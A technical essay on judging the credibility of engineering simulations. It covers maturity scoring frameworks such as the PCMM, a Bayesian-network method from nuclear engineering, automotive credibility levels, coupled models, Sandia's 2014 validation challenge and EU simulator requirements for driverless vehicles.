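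Comparing each score with a requirement avoids this difficulty. In *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, Blattnig, Green and colleagues proposed a scale at NASA's Langley Research Center that distinguishes the required level of rigour from the achieved one, much as the PCMM does in its second pass. The overall result can then be yes if every element meets its requirement and no otherwise. Renumbering the levels doesn't change this result, and the engineer can set a lower requirement for geometry and a higher one for validation. However, the result is only as sensible as the requirements, and it treats an element that narrowly misses its requirement the same as one that falls far short.

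### From levels to probabilities

A yes-or-no answer is also awkward when the evidence conflicts, as when one experiment supports a simulation and another casts doubt on it. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, Lin and Dinh (2020) try to turn such evidence into a probability. They work in nuclear engineering, where full-scale accident data are scarce and analysts must rely on small experiments.

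They first set out the case for a simulation as an argument, using *Goal Structuring Notation*, a type of diagram in which each claim rests on smaller claims and finally on evidence. The top claim is that the simulation is adequate for a given scenario. It rests on two others:

- The validation result is acceptable, meaning that the predictions are close enough to the measurements.
- The data are applicable to the real scenario. This claim rests in turn on the relevance of the physics, on whether the experiment covers the right scale, and on whether the measurements are precise enough.

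For example, measurements in a curved pipe are irrelevant to a straight one, because the flow behaves differently. Measurements in a straight pipe may be relevant but still fail on scale if the flow was much slower than in the reactor.

A *Bayesian network* turns this diagram into a calculation. Each claim has a probability, and a table gives that probability for every combination of values of the claims beneath it. Lin and Dinh mostly reduce the levels to yes or no. In their case study, a validation result is acceptable if the prediction error is below 20%. An assessor then rates the strength of their belief in each "yes" from 0 to 1. Lin and Dinh stress that these numbers describe a state of knowledge, not frequencies.

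The tables contain the following values:

| What is known | Probability |
|---|---|
| **The data are applicable, if:** | |
| the physics is irrelevant | 0 |
| the physics is relevant, but scale and precision are both inadequate | 0.05 |
| only the scale is inadequate | 0.20 |
| only the precision is inadequate | 0.60 |
| all three are satisfactory | 1 |
| **The simulation is adequate, if:** | |
| the data are not applicable, but the validation result is acceptable | 0.25 |
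| the data are applicable, but the validation result is unacceptable | 0.30 |
| both are satisfactory | 1 |

Suppose the engineer applies these values to the test-pit burns. The physics is relevant, the measurements are precise and the predictions agree well with them, but the burns used undamaged housings. If she treats this gap like an inadequate scale, the data are applicable with a probability of 0.20, and the simulation is adequate with a probability of

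0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40

If she gives the burns a 50% chance of covering a damaged housing, the probability that the data apply is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60, and the result rises to 0.70.

Lin and Dinh say that the values for data applicability are arbitrary and express the relative importance of different shortcomings. They base the tables on expert knowledge of how the claims depend on each other. The choice of values has a large effect. If an expert valued good agreement with inapplicable data at 0.05 instead of 0.25, the engineer's 0.40 would fall to 0.24.

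### The flood case study

Lin and Dinh try the method on a flood that enters a building at a nuclear plant and disables a diesel generator. The simulation represents water as many moving particles and predicts the force on structures. They compare its predictions with two sets of experiments. In the first, water from a breaking dam hits a fixed object, and the prediction is off by 3.6%. In the second, solid objects fall or float in water, and the predictions are off by 5.5% and 4.4%. All three errors are well below the 20% limit, but the second set of experiments is too small in scale to represent the flood.

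The dam-break data alone lead to a belief of 100% that the simulation is adequate, and the moving objects alone to 36%. With both together, the network gives 83%. The published numbers fit a weighted average, with a weight of 0.73 for the dam break and 0.27 for the moving objects:

0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 36% = 83%

So the method still ends in an average. Averaging beliefs is easier to defend than averaging ordinal levels, since probabilities have a defined scale, but the weights still have to come from somewhere. Lin and Dinh calculate them from a formula:

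weight ∝ m × EMU + n × RPP

Here m is the significance of the experiment, n is the importance of the physics, EMU is a grade for how well the experimenters know their measurement uncertainty, and RPP is how closely the experiment resembles the real conditions. Lin and Dinh chose several of these inputs based on their own knowledge.

The listed inputs don't reproduce the paper's weights. The dam break gets 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 1 = 3.1 and the moving objects get 3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.17 = 0.54, which would make the shares 85% and 15% and the combined belief about 90%. The EMU values also seem to be swapped. The paper's definition gives better-known uncertainty a higher value, but the dam-break data get the higher value even though they have no uncertainty information and come from points read off published graphs. Correcting this would give shares of 79% and 21% and a belief of 86%. None of these changes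 would overturn the conclusion, but the reported 83% is less precise than it looks.

Lin and Dinh's own sensitivity analysis supports this. When they vary the weight of the dam break from 0.44 to 1, the belief ranges from 64% to 100%. When they treat the scaling evidence as unknown, the belief drops to 71%. They also assume that the code is verified, so an undetected programming error would not lower the result.

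They also report that the method reduces the expected loss from the flood by 30%, from $71.67 with an undecided 50/50 judgment to $50 with an 83% belief that the simulation is adequate. The calculation uses invented losses of $10, $50 and $100 for light, moderate and severe damage, and assumes that an adequate simulation is wrong by at most 20% and an inadequate one by at most 100%.

But the flood and the building are the same in both calculations, and only the belief in the simulation has changed. Trusting the simulation completely would have lowered the calculated loss further, to $36. The calculation also averages the two possible errors, giving roughly 0.83 × 20% + 0.17 × 100% = 34%. At that error, all 60 wave cycles in the example cause moderate damage. Yet if the simulation is inadequate, which Lin and Dinh consider 17% likely, all 60 cause severe damage. A decision maker who sees only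 the averaged result would miss this severe damage, which is the outcome that matters most.

### Where the expert judgment goes

The network moves expert judgment to an earlier stage. In an ordinary review, an expert looks at two conflicting experiments and decides whether the simulation is good enough. Here the expert chooses the thresholds, beliefs, conditional probabilities and weights, and the computer calculates the final percentage. This helps when two experts disagree, because they can find the number they disagree about and see how much it affects the result. In the engineer's case, they could argue about whether 0.25 is too generous. But experts may find it harder to choose a dozen abstract probabilities than to judge the simulation directly, and a manager may mistake the final percentage for a measured success rate.

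The nuclear engineers Athe and Dinh also use arguments in *A framework for assessment of predictive capability maturity*. They combine Goal Structuring Notation with the PCMM and the *Analytic Hierarchy Process*, which derives weights from pairwise comparisons. If an expert considers the validation results three times as important as the applicability of the data, for example, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Athe and Dinh add a third kind of evidence, on process quality, to check whether people followed the required procedures and whether the other evidence is trustworthy. Lin and Dinh leave this out of their network, so a carelessly documented experiment could count as much as a carefully documented one if both had the same grades.

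At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues also combined the notation with maturity assessment. Their framework covers models that predict when boiling water suddenly carries much less heat away from a surface, which regulators need to know to set a reactor's safety limits. Lin and Dinh say the framework treats credibility as a yes-or-no question of whether someone can trust the model for its intended purpose. They object that getting experts with different backgrounds to agree on such an argument may be expensive. Putting numbers on the argument makes any disagreement visible, but the experts still have to resolve it.

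### Minimum requirements for each purpose

The car industry has tried a simpler approach. *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025) defines four credibility levels by what a company wants to do with a simulation. Bosch, ZF and UNITY wrote the white paper for prostep ivip, an association of manufacturers, software providers and researchers. The three companies complain that many decision makers still order physical tests when reliable simulation results are available. In one case, engineers had simulated an overload of a steering system, but the company tested it physically anyway because the report did not state whether the system met its requirements.

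| Level | Purpose | What the results must support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trend behaviour | Comparing early design alternatives; no use in formal product testing |
| 2 | Quantitative predictions | Choosing the main design parameters, so that the first prototypes will probably pass their tests |
| 3 | Design evaluation | Replacing some physical tests, with statistical proof for the main working range |
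| 4 | Virtual product verification and validation | Replacing the physical tests of a requirement, with the effects of uncertainty analysed for the full working range |

Each level sets minimum requirements for process maturity, verification, and validation with uncertainty quantification. Each company decides how to handle a fourth factor, staff qualifications. A simulation must meet all the minimum requirements for its purpose, so excellent verification can't compensate for poor validation. The engineer who wants to approve a switch without burning a damaged housing would need level 4.

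The levels depend on the simulation's purpose, and only indirectly on how much harm a mistake could do. The white paper compares simulations of a steering rod and a windscreen wiper arm. If the rod breaks, people may die, while an overloaded wiper arm poses no direct danger. Both simulations evaluate a design, so both need level 3, but the rod needs a far more extensive verification and validation plan to reach it. A manager who sees "level 3" for both therefore can't tell how thorough either assessment was.

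Another example shows how loosely a company could apply the requirements. An engineer uses data sheets to select a motor for a car window. A wrong choice would mean losing about €20,000 and three weeks, and the white paper assigns the task to level 2. It considers the requirements for this level met because simulations of this type are "proven and well established" for the task. This may be reasonable for a cheap motor, but it accepts a long record of use in place of a comparison with measurements.

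Under Bosch's own method, assessors consider 15 activities, such as checking for numerical errors and judging whether the test samples were representative, and grade the relevant ones from a ("nothing done") to d. For each, they also ask what could go wrong in the engineering task if the work stayed at that grade, and the decision maker accepts or rejects the remaining risks. The method does not produce an overall level, so individual weaknesses stay visible, but Bosch plans to add the four levels because its method lacks a clear link to the purpose of a simulation. ZF already uses its own version of the levels, with calibration as a separate factor, and has a board of test, simulation and product experts check each assessment.

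Two related schemes present the separate scores side by side. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) describes a "spider chart" from a 2024 prostep ivip paper. In such a chart, each score is a point on its own spoke, and lines join the points into a polygon. Weak spots are easy to see, but a reader may judge the simulation by the polygon's area, which depends on the order of the spokes. With five spokes, the scores 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 enclose 31% more area than the same scores ordered 3, 1, 3, 1, 1.

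The other scheme comes from IRT SystemX, a French research institute where several of the paper's authors work. Its questionnaire covers five axes: robustness and sensitivity, model uncertainty and margin, verification, validation, and use. Each axis has a minimum score that depends on how critical the simulation is, how far the design has progressed, and whether the model will become part of a larger simulation.

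### Credible models in a coupled simulation

Most industrial simulations combine several models. To predict when a shaft will fail from fatigue, for example, ZF may need one model for the stress and another for the damage it causes. Car makers also get models from suppliers, often as compiled files that run without revealing the supplier's know-how. They then have to rely largely on what the supplier reports about the model's credibility.

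Barbedienne and colleagues conclude that no existing method is sufficient for working out the credibility of such an assembly from the credibility of its parts. One reason is that acceptable errors in the parts can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole. Suppose the switch simulation combines models of the fire, the foam and the switch, each of which may be wrong by 5%. The original prediction of 138 °C is a rise of 118 °C from a starting temperature of 20 °C. If the rise is proportional to the output of each model, and the true value for one model is 5% higher than predicted, the peak is 20 + 118 × 1.05 = 144 °C, which is below the limit of 150 °C. If the true values for all three are 5% higher, the peak is 20 + 118 × 1.05³ = 157 °C, and the switch fails.

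Coupling can also create behaviour that none of the models shows alone. Suppose the foam model predicts that every kilowatt of heat from the fire releases gas that adds another 0.8 kilowatts, which releases more gas, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the original heat. If the true figure is 10% higher, at 0.88, the total is 1/(1 − 0.88) = 8.3 times, or 67% more than predicted. A test of the foam model alone would show only the 10% error.

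Third, one model may give another model inputs outside the range in which anyone has tested it. If experimenters validated the foam model at up to 1,100 °C and the fire model sends it gas at 1,300 °C, both models may deserve their high scores, but the foam model's validation does not cover that temperature.

Conversely, a poor model may do no harm if it hardly affects the result. Barbedienne and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how strongly each model influences the output that matters for the decision. They review several methods, whose costs differ enormously. The figures below are for an assembly with 40 uncertain parameters:

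| Method | How it works | Simulation runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity analysis | Change each parameter slightly from its usual value | 41 | Valid only near that value |
| Morris method | Repeat such changes from 10 random starting points | 410 | Ranks parameters but does not quantify their interactions precisely |
| Sobol indices | Divide the variation of the output among the parameters and their interactions, here with 1,000 samples | 42,000 | Very expensive; assumes independent parameters |
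| Granger causality or lasso regression | Look for statistical links between the signals that the models exchange | 1 | Finds mainly linear relationships |

The first three methods measure the influence of parameters, but the engineer wants to know the influence of whole models. If only one of the foam model's twelve parameters affects the switch, it is unclear whether the whole foam model is influential. Its equations could also be wrong in a way that no parameter represents.

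Barbedienne and colleagues see more promise in *ablation studies*, in which researchers remove parts of a neural network to find out which ones matter. Removing the foam model would leave the switch model with no heat input, but an engineer could instead swap in a cruder foam model and see how far the predicted peak moves. If the peak moves by 1 °C, the details of the foam model probably matter little. If it moves by 20 °C, she should examine the foam model closely.

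This is still a proposal, and they don't test it on a real assembly. It would also miss any error that the detailed and crude versions share. If both used the same wrong value for the foam's density, swapping one for the other might barely change the peak, which would wrongly reassure the engineer.

The more direct remedy is to compare the whole assembly with experiments, as the PCMM requires at its highest validation level. But Barbedienne and colleagues point out that the experimental data are often unavailable, especially early in a design or when companies can't share their test results. The engineer would then have very little evidence about how the three models behave together, even though each is well documented.

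## Whether higher maturity scores go with more accurate predictions

The engineer in the switch example might assume that a simulation scoring 3 in every row predicts temperatures more accurately than one scoring 1 in every row. This could mean that its predictions are closer to the measured values, or that the measured values fall within its error bars more often.

Oberkampf and colleagues generally expect accuracy to rise with the scores, though not one-to-one. Their example of the welded joints shows why the two versions of the question need separate answers. The team's scores change from [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0] to [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1] when it starts to vary the strength of the welds. Suppose the original run predicted that the component would break at a load of 50 kilonewtons, and it later breaks at 44 in a test. With varied welds, the team predicts a load between 41 and 59, with 50 still in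 the middle. The error is still 6 kilonewtons, but the team now gives a range, which it hadn't done before, and that range contains the measured value.

Improving one part of a simulation can make its prediction less accurate. In the weekend model, the mesh and the conductivity value caused temperature errors of 16 and 15 degrees that nearly cancelled. If the colleague refines the mesh, the score for solution verification goes up, but the prediction rises from 143 to 159 °C and its error grows from 1 degree to 15. The error shrinks again only when somebody finds the mistake in the foam data.

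The link between maturity and accuracy is probably stronger for some elements than for others. Code verification removes programming errors, and the upper levels of solution verification require small numerical errors, so both should bring predictions closer to the exact solution of the equations. Validation and uncertainty quantification mostly measure errors, so they improve a prediction only if somebody acts on the results. Oberkampf and colleagues base their expectation on experience and give no data for it.

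### The storage tanks of the 2014 challenge

For a workshop in May 2014, Sandia set a problem that comes fairly close to a test, since several teams had to predict the same number and judge the credibility of their own predictions. Hu (2014), in *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Workshop*, tells the story of an invented company that stores a "Mystery Liquid" under pressure in a large number of tanks. During a routine safety test, the wall of one tank moved more than the specification allows. No tank has ever failed, but the company wants to know whether it must retire them all. It has the following measurements:

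| Tanks | Where the tests took place | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Tank 0, which exceeded the specification | Laboratory, where technicians cut it up | Wall thickness, stiffness and yield stress (the stress at which the wall material deforms permanently) |
| Tanks 1 and 2, its neighbours | Laboratory | Radius and length; wall movement at 4 places under gas pressure, in six tests per tank |
| Tanks 3 to 6 | In service | Wall movement at 20 places under gas and liquid, in three tests per tank |

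Sandia also supplied a program that calculates the stress in the wall, with a choice of four meshes. The program covers only the cylindrical middle of a tank and can't represent a wall of uneven thickness. The teams were not allowed to change the program. They had to predict the probability that the stress exceeds the yield stress, find the operating conditions that keep this probability below 1 in 1,000, assess the credibility of their predictions and recommend what to do with the tanks.

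Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016) explain in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* that the data were limited. The fleet has 450 tanks, and the measurements come from seven of them (Choudhary and colleagues count six). Nobody measured the stress itself. The answer depends most on the yield stress, and the data for it come from ten places on the one tank that had exceeded the specification.

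Accounts of the turnout differ. Hu's slides mention seven participants. Hu, Carnes and Orient count ten groups in *Introduction*. *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* discusses the five responses that appeared in a journal. Hu (2015) lists the answers of six unnamed groups in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*. The last column of the table is each probability multiplied by 450, which assumes that the probability applies to every tank.

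| Group | Probability of failure | Hu's remark | Expected failures in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0075 and 0.0068 | High uncertainty | About 3 |
| C | Between 0 and 0.0034 | | 0 to 1.5 |
| D | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 99% confidence | Practically none |
| E | 0 | Low credibility of the simulation | None |
| F | No prediction | Data too poor | |

The highest probability is 15 trillion times the lowest nonzero one. In the earlier heated-slab challenge, the estimates differed by a factor of ten, but all the analysts agreed that the slab failed its requirement. In this challenge, the teams split between replacing the tanks, keeping them and making no decision, according to Hu's poster *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*.

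The clean safety record can't show which group's prediction is most accurate. If all 450 tanks had been through the same load once, a failure probability of 0.0075 would leave only a 3% chance of no failures, which counts somewhat against groups A and B. At 0.0034, the chance would be 22%, so the record hardly helps to choose between the upper end of group C's range and group D's answer. Group D's number also looks too precise for the data. On a bell curve, 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ corresponds to a value about eight standard deviations from the mean, and ten measurements of yield stress can't show what happens that far out.

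Group C's range is the one that Choudhary and colleagues published, with Oberkampf among the co-authors. They avoid assumptions that they can't defend, and accept that this makes their uncertainty larger, and sometimes much larger, than in a conventional analysis. They picked 50 combinations of the poorly known quantities and ran 200 random cases for each, which makes 10,000 runs. This was affordable only on the second-coarsest mesh:

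| Mesh | Processor hours per run | Numerical uncertainty in the highest stress |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 12 | 31.2% |
| Medium | 105 | 24.1% |
| Fine | 1,100 | 17.0% |
| Finest | 10,200 | 11.3% |

The slow program that Sandia's quick one stood in for would have needed about a million processor hours to do the 10,000 runs on the medium mesh, and a hundred million on the finest. The calculated stress fell as the mesh got finer, so the medium mesh probably overstates it. Choudhary and colleagues allowed for this by extending their range of stresses downward only. This correction did not lower the upper limit of 0.0034, though a finer mesh might well have. The team called the tanks unsafe but conceded that someone could read such a wide range as showing that they may be safe.

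### How Beghini and Hough used the PCMM

One of the teams organised its credibility assessment around the PCMM. Beghini and Hough (2014), in *Surrogate-Based V&V*, wanted to use as few simulations as possible, so they fitted a *surrogate*, a quick formula that imitates a slow simulation. They first adjusted the material properties to the measurements on the coarsest mesh, then carried the result forward to each finer one. With 50 further runs on the second-finest mesh, they arrived at a failure probability of 0, and put a row of exclamation and question marks after it. They then went through the six elements:

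| Element | Beghini and Hough's assessment |
|---|---|
| Geometric fidelity | The exercise gave no scope for it |
| Physics fidelity | Low, by definition |
| Code verification | The code crashes for some inputs |
| Solution verification | They understood how the results of the four meshes were related |
| Validation | They had not spent enough time on it |
| Uncertainty quantification | They had done some, but the part for validation was incomplete, and they still had to include the surrogate's own errors |

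The crash came from a formula that has no solution when the liquid level is higher than the tank's diameter. That can't happen in a real tank, so either the inputs or the code's value for the radius must have been wrong. Choudhary and colleagues noticed a bias in how the code treats the radius, which may be the cause.

Beghini and Hough concluded that the model was not credible enough for a decision, and wanted to use the assessment to request resources for the parts of the model and data that needed them most. Their slides describe each element in words and assign no levels, but an assessor would probably score most of the elements 0 or 1. The journal version, *ASME V&V challenge problem*, also maps the evidence into the PCMM to assess the model's credibility.

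Hu called all six responses valid and said that there was no "right" answer. This is fair as a comment on the teams' strategies, but the predictions of groups A and D can't both be close to the truth. Sandia generated the measurements with a "truth model" that the teams didn't see. Hu and Orient (2016) later published the model, along with the code and the data, in *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge*. In principle, somebody could use the model to calculate how often the invented tanks fail, and then rank the predictions.

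We would still learn little from the ranking about whether higher maturity scores go with more accurate predictions. Hu lists no maturity scores for the teams, and anyone who scored them now would already know their answers. Five numerical predictions are also too few to show a pattern.

### Contests with a measured answer

Sandia has also run contests that test predictions against experiments. Ravi-Chandar's *Summit on Predictive Modeling of Ductile Failure* describes the second Sandia Fracture Challenge, which began in May 2014. Teams had to predict ductile failure, in which a metal stretches considerably before it tears. The organisers gave them the results of some basic tests on a structural alloy to calibrate their models. Fourteen teams submitted blind predictions for comparison with Sandia's experiments.

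The teams could not adjust their models to a result they had not seen. But a measured result may not be a single value. In Sandia's first public fracture contest, in 2012, the specimens did not all crack along the same path. Contest organisers therefore have to test several specimens and decide how to treat a team that predicts one of the observed paths.

Prediction contests could show whether maturity goes with accuracy only if someone graded the maturity of every team's work before the tests. Knowing why the teams made different choices would also help. Glickman and Romero (2017), in *Analyst-to-Analyst Variability in Simulation-Based Prediction*, interviewed volunteers at several points while they solved the same problem in engineering and statistics. Similar interviews in a contest might show whether the successful teams did more thorough work or just happened to choose a better model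 of the metal.

Weather forecasters have a great advantage here because they can check each day's forecast against measurements the next day. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) calls the comparison of two forecasting methods relatively straightforward, because there are so many forecasts to check. An engineer who simulates how hot a switch gets in a crash fire does so because she can't measure it, and she hopes such a fire never happens.

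### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would need independent assessors to score each simulation before anyone ran the experiment used to test it. The simulation teams would then make blind predictions with stated uncertainty ranges, and the researchers would compare the maturity scores with the prediction errors.

Several teams would have to work on each problem, because difficult problems can hide a benefit. Organisations tend to demand more evidence for high-consequence systems, and these may be harder to predict. Suppose four teams have these results:

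| Problem | Score for validation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 4% |
| Easy | 2 | 3% |
| Hard | 2 | 20% |
| Hard | 3 | 15% |

On each problem, the team with the higher score has the smaller error. But pooling the results gives an average error of 4% at level 1, 11.5% at level 2 and 15% at level 3, so careful work appears to make predictions worse.

*Rank correlation* suits maturity scores because it uses only their order, which avoids the difficulty with averages of ordinal levels. The researchers rank the teams by score and again by error, take the difference d between each team's two ranks, and calculate

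r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of teams. The result is −1 if a higher score always goes with a smaller error, and close to 0 if there is no relation. For example, suppose five teams score 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 for solution verification, and their errors are 12, 15, 6, 9 and 4 °C. The ranks by score are 1 to 5 and the ranks by error are 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 16 = 36. This gives r = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. It looks impressive, but with only five teams, chance alone produces a value of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time.

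How many teams the study needs depends on how strong the relation really is. The usual approximation gives these numbers for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

| True strength of the correlation (ignoring the sign) | Teams needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 14 |
| 0.5 | About 31 |
| 0.3 | About 90 |
| 0.2 | About 205 |

A single contest with fourteen teams would therefore be large enough to reliably detect a relation between maturity and error only if that relation were very strong. If the true correlation had a strength of 0.3, the contest would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about eight contests of the same size, partly because ranking the teams separately within each contest loses some information.

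If assessors scored inconsistently, the study would need even more teams. If only half of the variation in the scores reflected real differences between the teams' work, a true correlation of 0.5 would look like 0.35, and the study would need about 64 teams instead of 31. The researchers would also have to name one main element beforehand. If they tested all six separately and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26%.

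The second version of the question, about error bars, needs a different measure. Counting how often the ranges contain the measured value is not enough, since a team could always succeed by predicting a switch temperature between 0 and 1,000 °C. Statisticians therefore also charge for width. For ranges that should contain the measured value 90% of the time, a standard penalty is

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance of the measured value from the range

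where the distance is zero if the value lies inside. Suppose the measured peak is 144 °C. An analyst who predicted 120 to 156 °C gets a penalty of 36. One who predicted 136 to 140 °C gets 4 + 20 × 4 = 84, even though the middle of each range is 138 °C. If mature uncertainty quantification does what it should, teams with higher scores in that row should have lower penalties on average.

It is unclear whether anyone has compared PCMM scores with prediction errors. Sandia's four trials in 2013 tested the assessment procedure but didn't make this comparison. The software CMM does have outcome studies, though they have weaknesses.

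Even a successful study would cover only cases where someone can run the experiment. The engineer would have to assume that a relation found for torn metal specimens or test-pit burns also holds for accidents that nobody can stage.

### Scoring the results instead of the work

An alternative is to calculate the score from how well the simulation has matched experiments. Hemez, Atamturktur and Unal's Predictive Maturity Index, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, relies more on such comparisons than the PCMM does. Rider and colleagues describe it as much more focused on validation and uncertainty, but "a bit lax" about software and numerical errors.

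A simple invented score, which is not the Los Alamos formula, shows what such a calculation has to take into account:

score = C × (1 − E) × (1 − K/N)

Here C is the share of the intended conditions that the experiments cover, E is the average relative error in those experiments, K is the number of parameters the analyst adjusted to fit them, and N is the number of experiments. Suppose the engineer cares about winds of up to 10 metres per second, and the crew has run 12 burns in winds of up to 6.

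| Situation | C | E | K | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 0.08 | 3 | 12 | 0.41 |
| The analyst adjusts three more parameters | 0.6 | 0.03 | 6 | 12 | 0.29 |
| The crew instead adds a burn at 10 metres per second | 1.0 | 0.10 | 3 | 13 | 0.69 |

Adjusting more parameters improves the fit but lowers the score, which is sensible because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. The additional burn raises the score even though it increases the average error, because the engineer now knows something about strong winds.

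A score of this kind depends directly on accuracy, but one burn at 10 metres per second raises C to 1 even though the crew has tested nothing between 6 and 10. Coverage also shrinks quickly when several conditions matter. If the burns cover 60% of the range for each of five conditions, they cover only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the combinations. All the burns used undamaged housings, so they cover none of the accidents that worry the engineer. If the analyst counts damage as a condition, the score is 0 however good the model is, and if she leaves it out, the score doesn't address the engineer's main question.

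The formula is also arbitrary. Someone who cares less about coverage could replace C with its square root, which would reverse the ranking of some pairs of models. A good match with experiment also doesn't show why the model matched. The weekend model would do very well on E, but an assessor who looked at the mesh would have noticed one of its two mistakes.

### Errors that nobody has looked for

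That last case supports the best defense of maturity scores, which is that they are useful even if they don't predict the size of the error. An engineer who sees a 0 for solution verification knows that nobody has looked for numerical errors, and she can ask for that work before she signs. Rider and colleagues compare verification and validation to an annual medical check-up, which may bring unpleasant news but is good for the patient. They want teams to consider the items in a framework seriously and to give a rigorous justification for any they leave out.

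The tank challenge somewhat supports this view. A manager who received only Beghini and Hough's failure probability of 0 would probably have kept the tanks. A manager who also read their remarks on the six elements would have learned that the code crashed, that validation was incomplete and that he should not rely on the result. This warning was useful whether or not the true probability was close to 0.

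However, this reply is a better argument for the table's rows than for its columns, which are the maturity levels. The manager could also have learned from a plain checklist that nobody had finished the validation. The levels matter when a project requires a 3 instead of a 2. That requirement can cost a great deal, and it is hard to defend if neither the errors nor the error bars improve between those levels.

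A laboratory could investigate this with less effort than eight contests would take, by recording the prediction before and after each piece of work. In the switch example, refining the mesh and extrapolating moved the predicted peak from 138 to 144 °C, and correcting the conductivity in the weekend model would move its prediction by 15 degrees. From the records of a few dozen projects, the laboratory could learn which elements tend to change the predictions most, and at which level further work stops making a difference. It could not learn whether the final predictions were right, because a model could still have a wrong equation for the fire after all this work.

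## Simulation evidence in the approval of automated vehicles

Regulators who approve driverless vehicles have much the same difficulty as the engineer with the switch, because the events that worry them are too rare or too dangerous to stage often. In the EU, a *type-approval authority* checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. The authority has to decide whether a driverless vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", which EU law defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Fatal crashes are an obvious measure of this risk, but a test fleet would have to drive a very long way to record enough of them for a reliable comparison.

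Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 160 million kilometres (100 million miles), which is close to the American rate. If a driverless fleet crashed at the same rate r, the probability of driving d kilometres without a fatal crash would be e^(−r × d). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, the manufacturer has to bring this probability down to 5%:

d = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 × 160 million = 480 million kilometres

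A fleet of 200 vehicles, each driving 12 hours a day at 50 km/h, would need 11 years to cover this distance, without a single fatal crash. If the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers and the manufacturer wants an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at all, the distance rises to about 23 billion kilometres, which would take the same fleet more than 500 years. The manufacturer would also keep changing the software, and after each change somebody would have to decide whether the earlier kilometres still count.

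Simulation can test rare situations quickly. If a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van once in 200,000 kilometres, 480 million kilometres of driving would include 2,400 such encounters, and a simulator might run 2,400 variations overnight. But if the simulated radar detects cyclists more easily than a real one would, the same error will affect every variation.

### What the EU requires of a simulator

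*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is the legal basis for approving driverless vehicles that operate in a set area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in automated valet parking. The evidence for approval may come from simulations, test tracks and public roads, but not from simulations alone. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including one in which a cyclist crosses the vehicle's lane at 15 km/h.

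Part 4 of the regulation's third annex deals with the credibility of the *simulation toolchain*, the set of programs that the manufacturer uses for virtual tests. The manufacturer has to write a "simulation handbook" that covers five factors:

| Factor | What the manufacturer documents |
|---|---|
| Management | Changes in each version of the toolchain; the internal reviews; the version behind each result |
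| Experience and expertise | How the company trains and assesses the people who validate the simulator and those who use it |
| Analysis and description | Purpose, assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty; why the permitted mismatch with reality is acceptable |
| Data | Quality and coverage of the validation data; how analysts calibrated the models |
| Verification, validation and uncertainty | Tests of the code, numerical errors, sensitivity analysis, comparisons with reality, uncertainty of the results |

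Each factor is supposed to indicate a level of quality, and the simulation counts as credible if the levels obtained match those required. This resembles the PCMM's comparison of assessed and required scores, but the regulation defines no levels or descriptors and gives no procedure for deriving the required levels, so in practice it is a list of requirements. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on the assessment.

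How much work a credibility assessment takes depends on a criticality assessment, which considers how badly an error could hurt people and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some models need the full credibility assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for those in between. The outcome is an "envelope", the range of conditions in which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence.

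The authority, or a technical service that works for it, reads the handbook and may carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain. Its power to judge the analysts' experience is unclear. Sandia's revisers left this factor out of the PCMM as too sensitive, but the EU included it, with a clause that, taken literally, forbids the authority to replace its own judgment of the team's competence with the manufacturer's. The context suggests the opposite, that the authority should check how the company ensures competence and not overrule it on individual people.

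### A simulated radar in the assessment

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a driverless shuttle that travels at up to 40 km/h. Its engineers have simulated the radar, which sends out radio waves and detects objects by their echoes. The simulation traces virtual waves through a street scene, calculates the echoes from each surface, adds noise and passes a list of detected objects to the real driving software.

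The handbook starts with the simulation's purpose, which is to find out whether the shuttle brakes in time for a crossing cyclist. The radar model needs the full assessment because an undetected cyclist could die and the manufacturer relies heavily on the simulated results.

The manufacturer then has to justify how far the simulated radar may differ from the real one. At 40 km/h, the shuttle travels 5.6 metres during a reaction time of half a second and another 12.3 metres while braking at 5 m/s², or about 18 metres in total. Suppose the simulated radar first detects the cyclist at 30 metres. With a tolerance of 5 metres, the real radar may not detect him until he is 25 metres away, which still leaves the shuttle enough room to stop. With a tolerance of 15 metres, he may be only 15 metres away when the radar detects him, and the shuttle might hit him.

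Code verification is relatively easy for a radar simulation, because exact solutions are known for simple objects. For example, the echo from a metal sphere should become 16 times weaker when the distance doubles. The engineers can estimate the numerical error by tracing twice as many waves and checking whether the detections change. A sensitivity analysis might then show that the result depends mainly on the angle of the bicycle and the wetness of the road.

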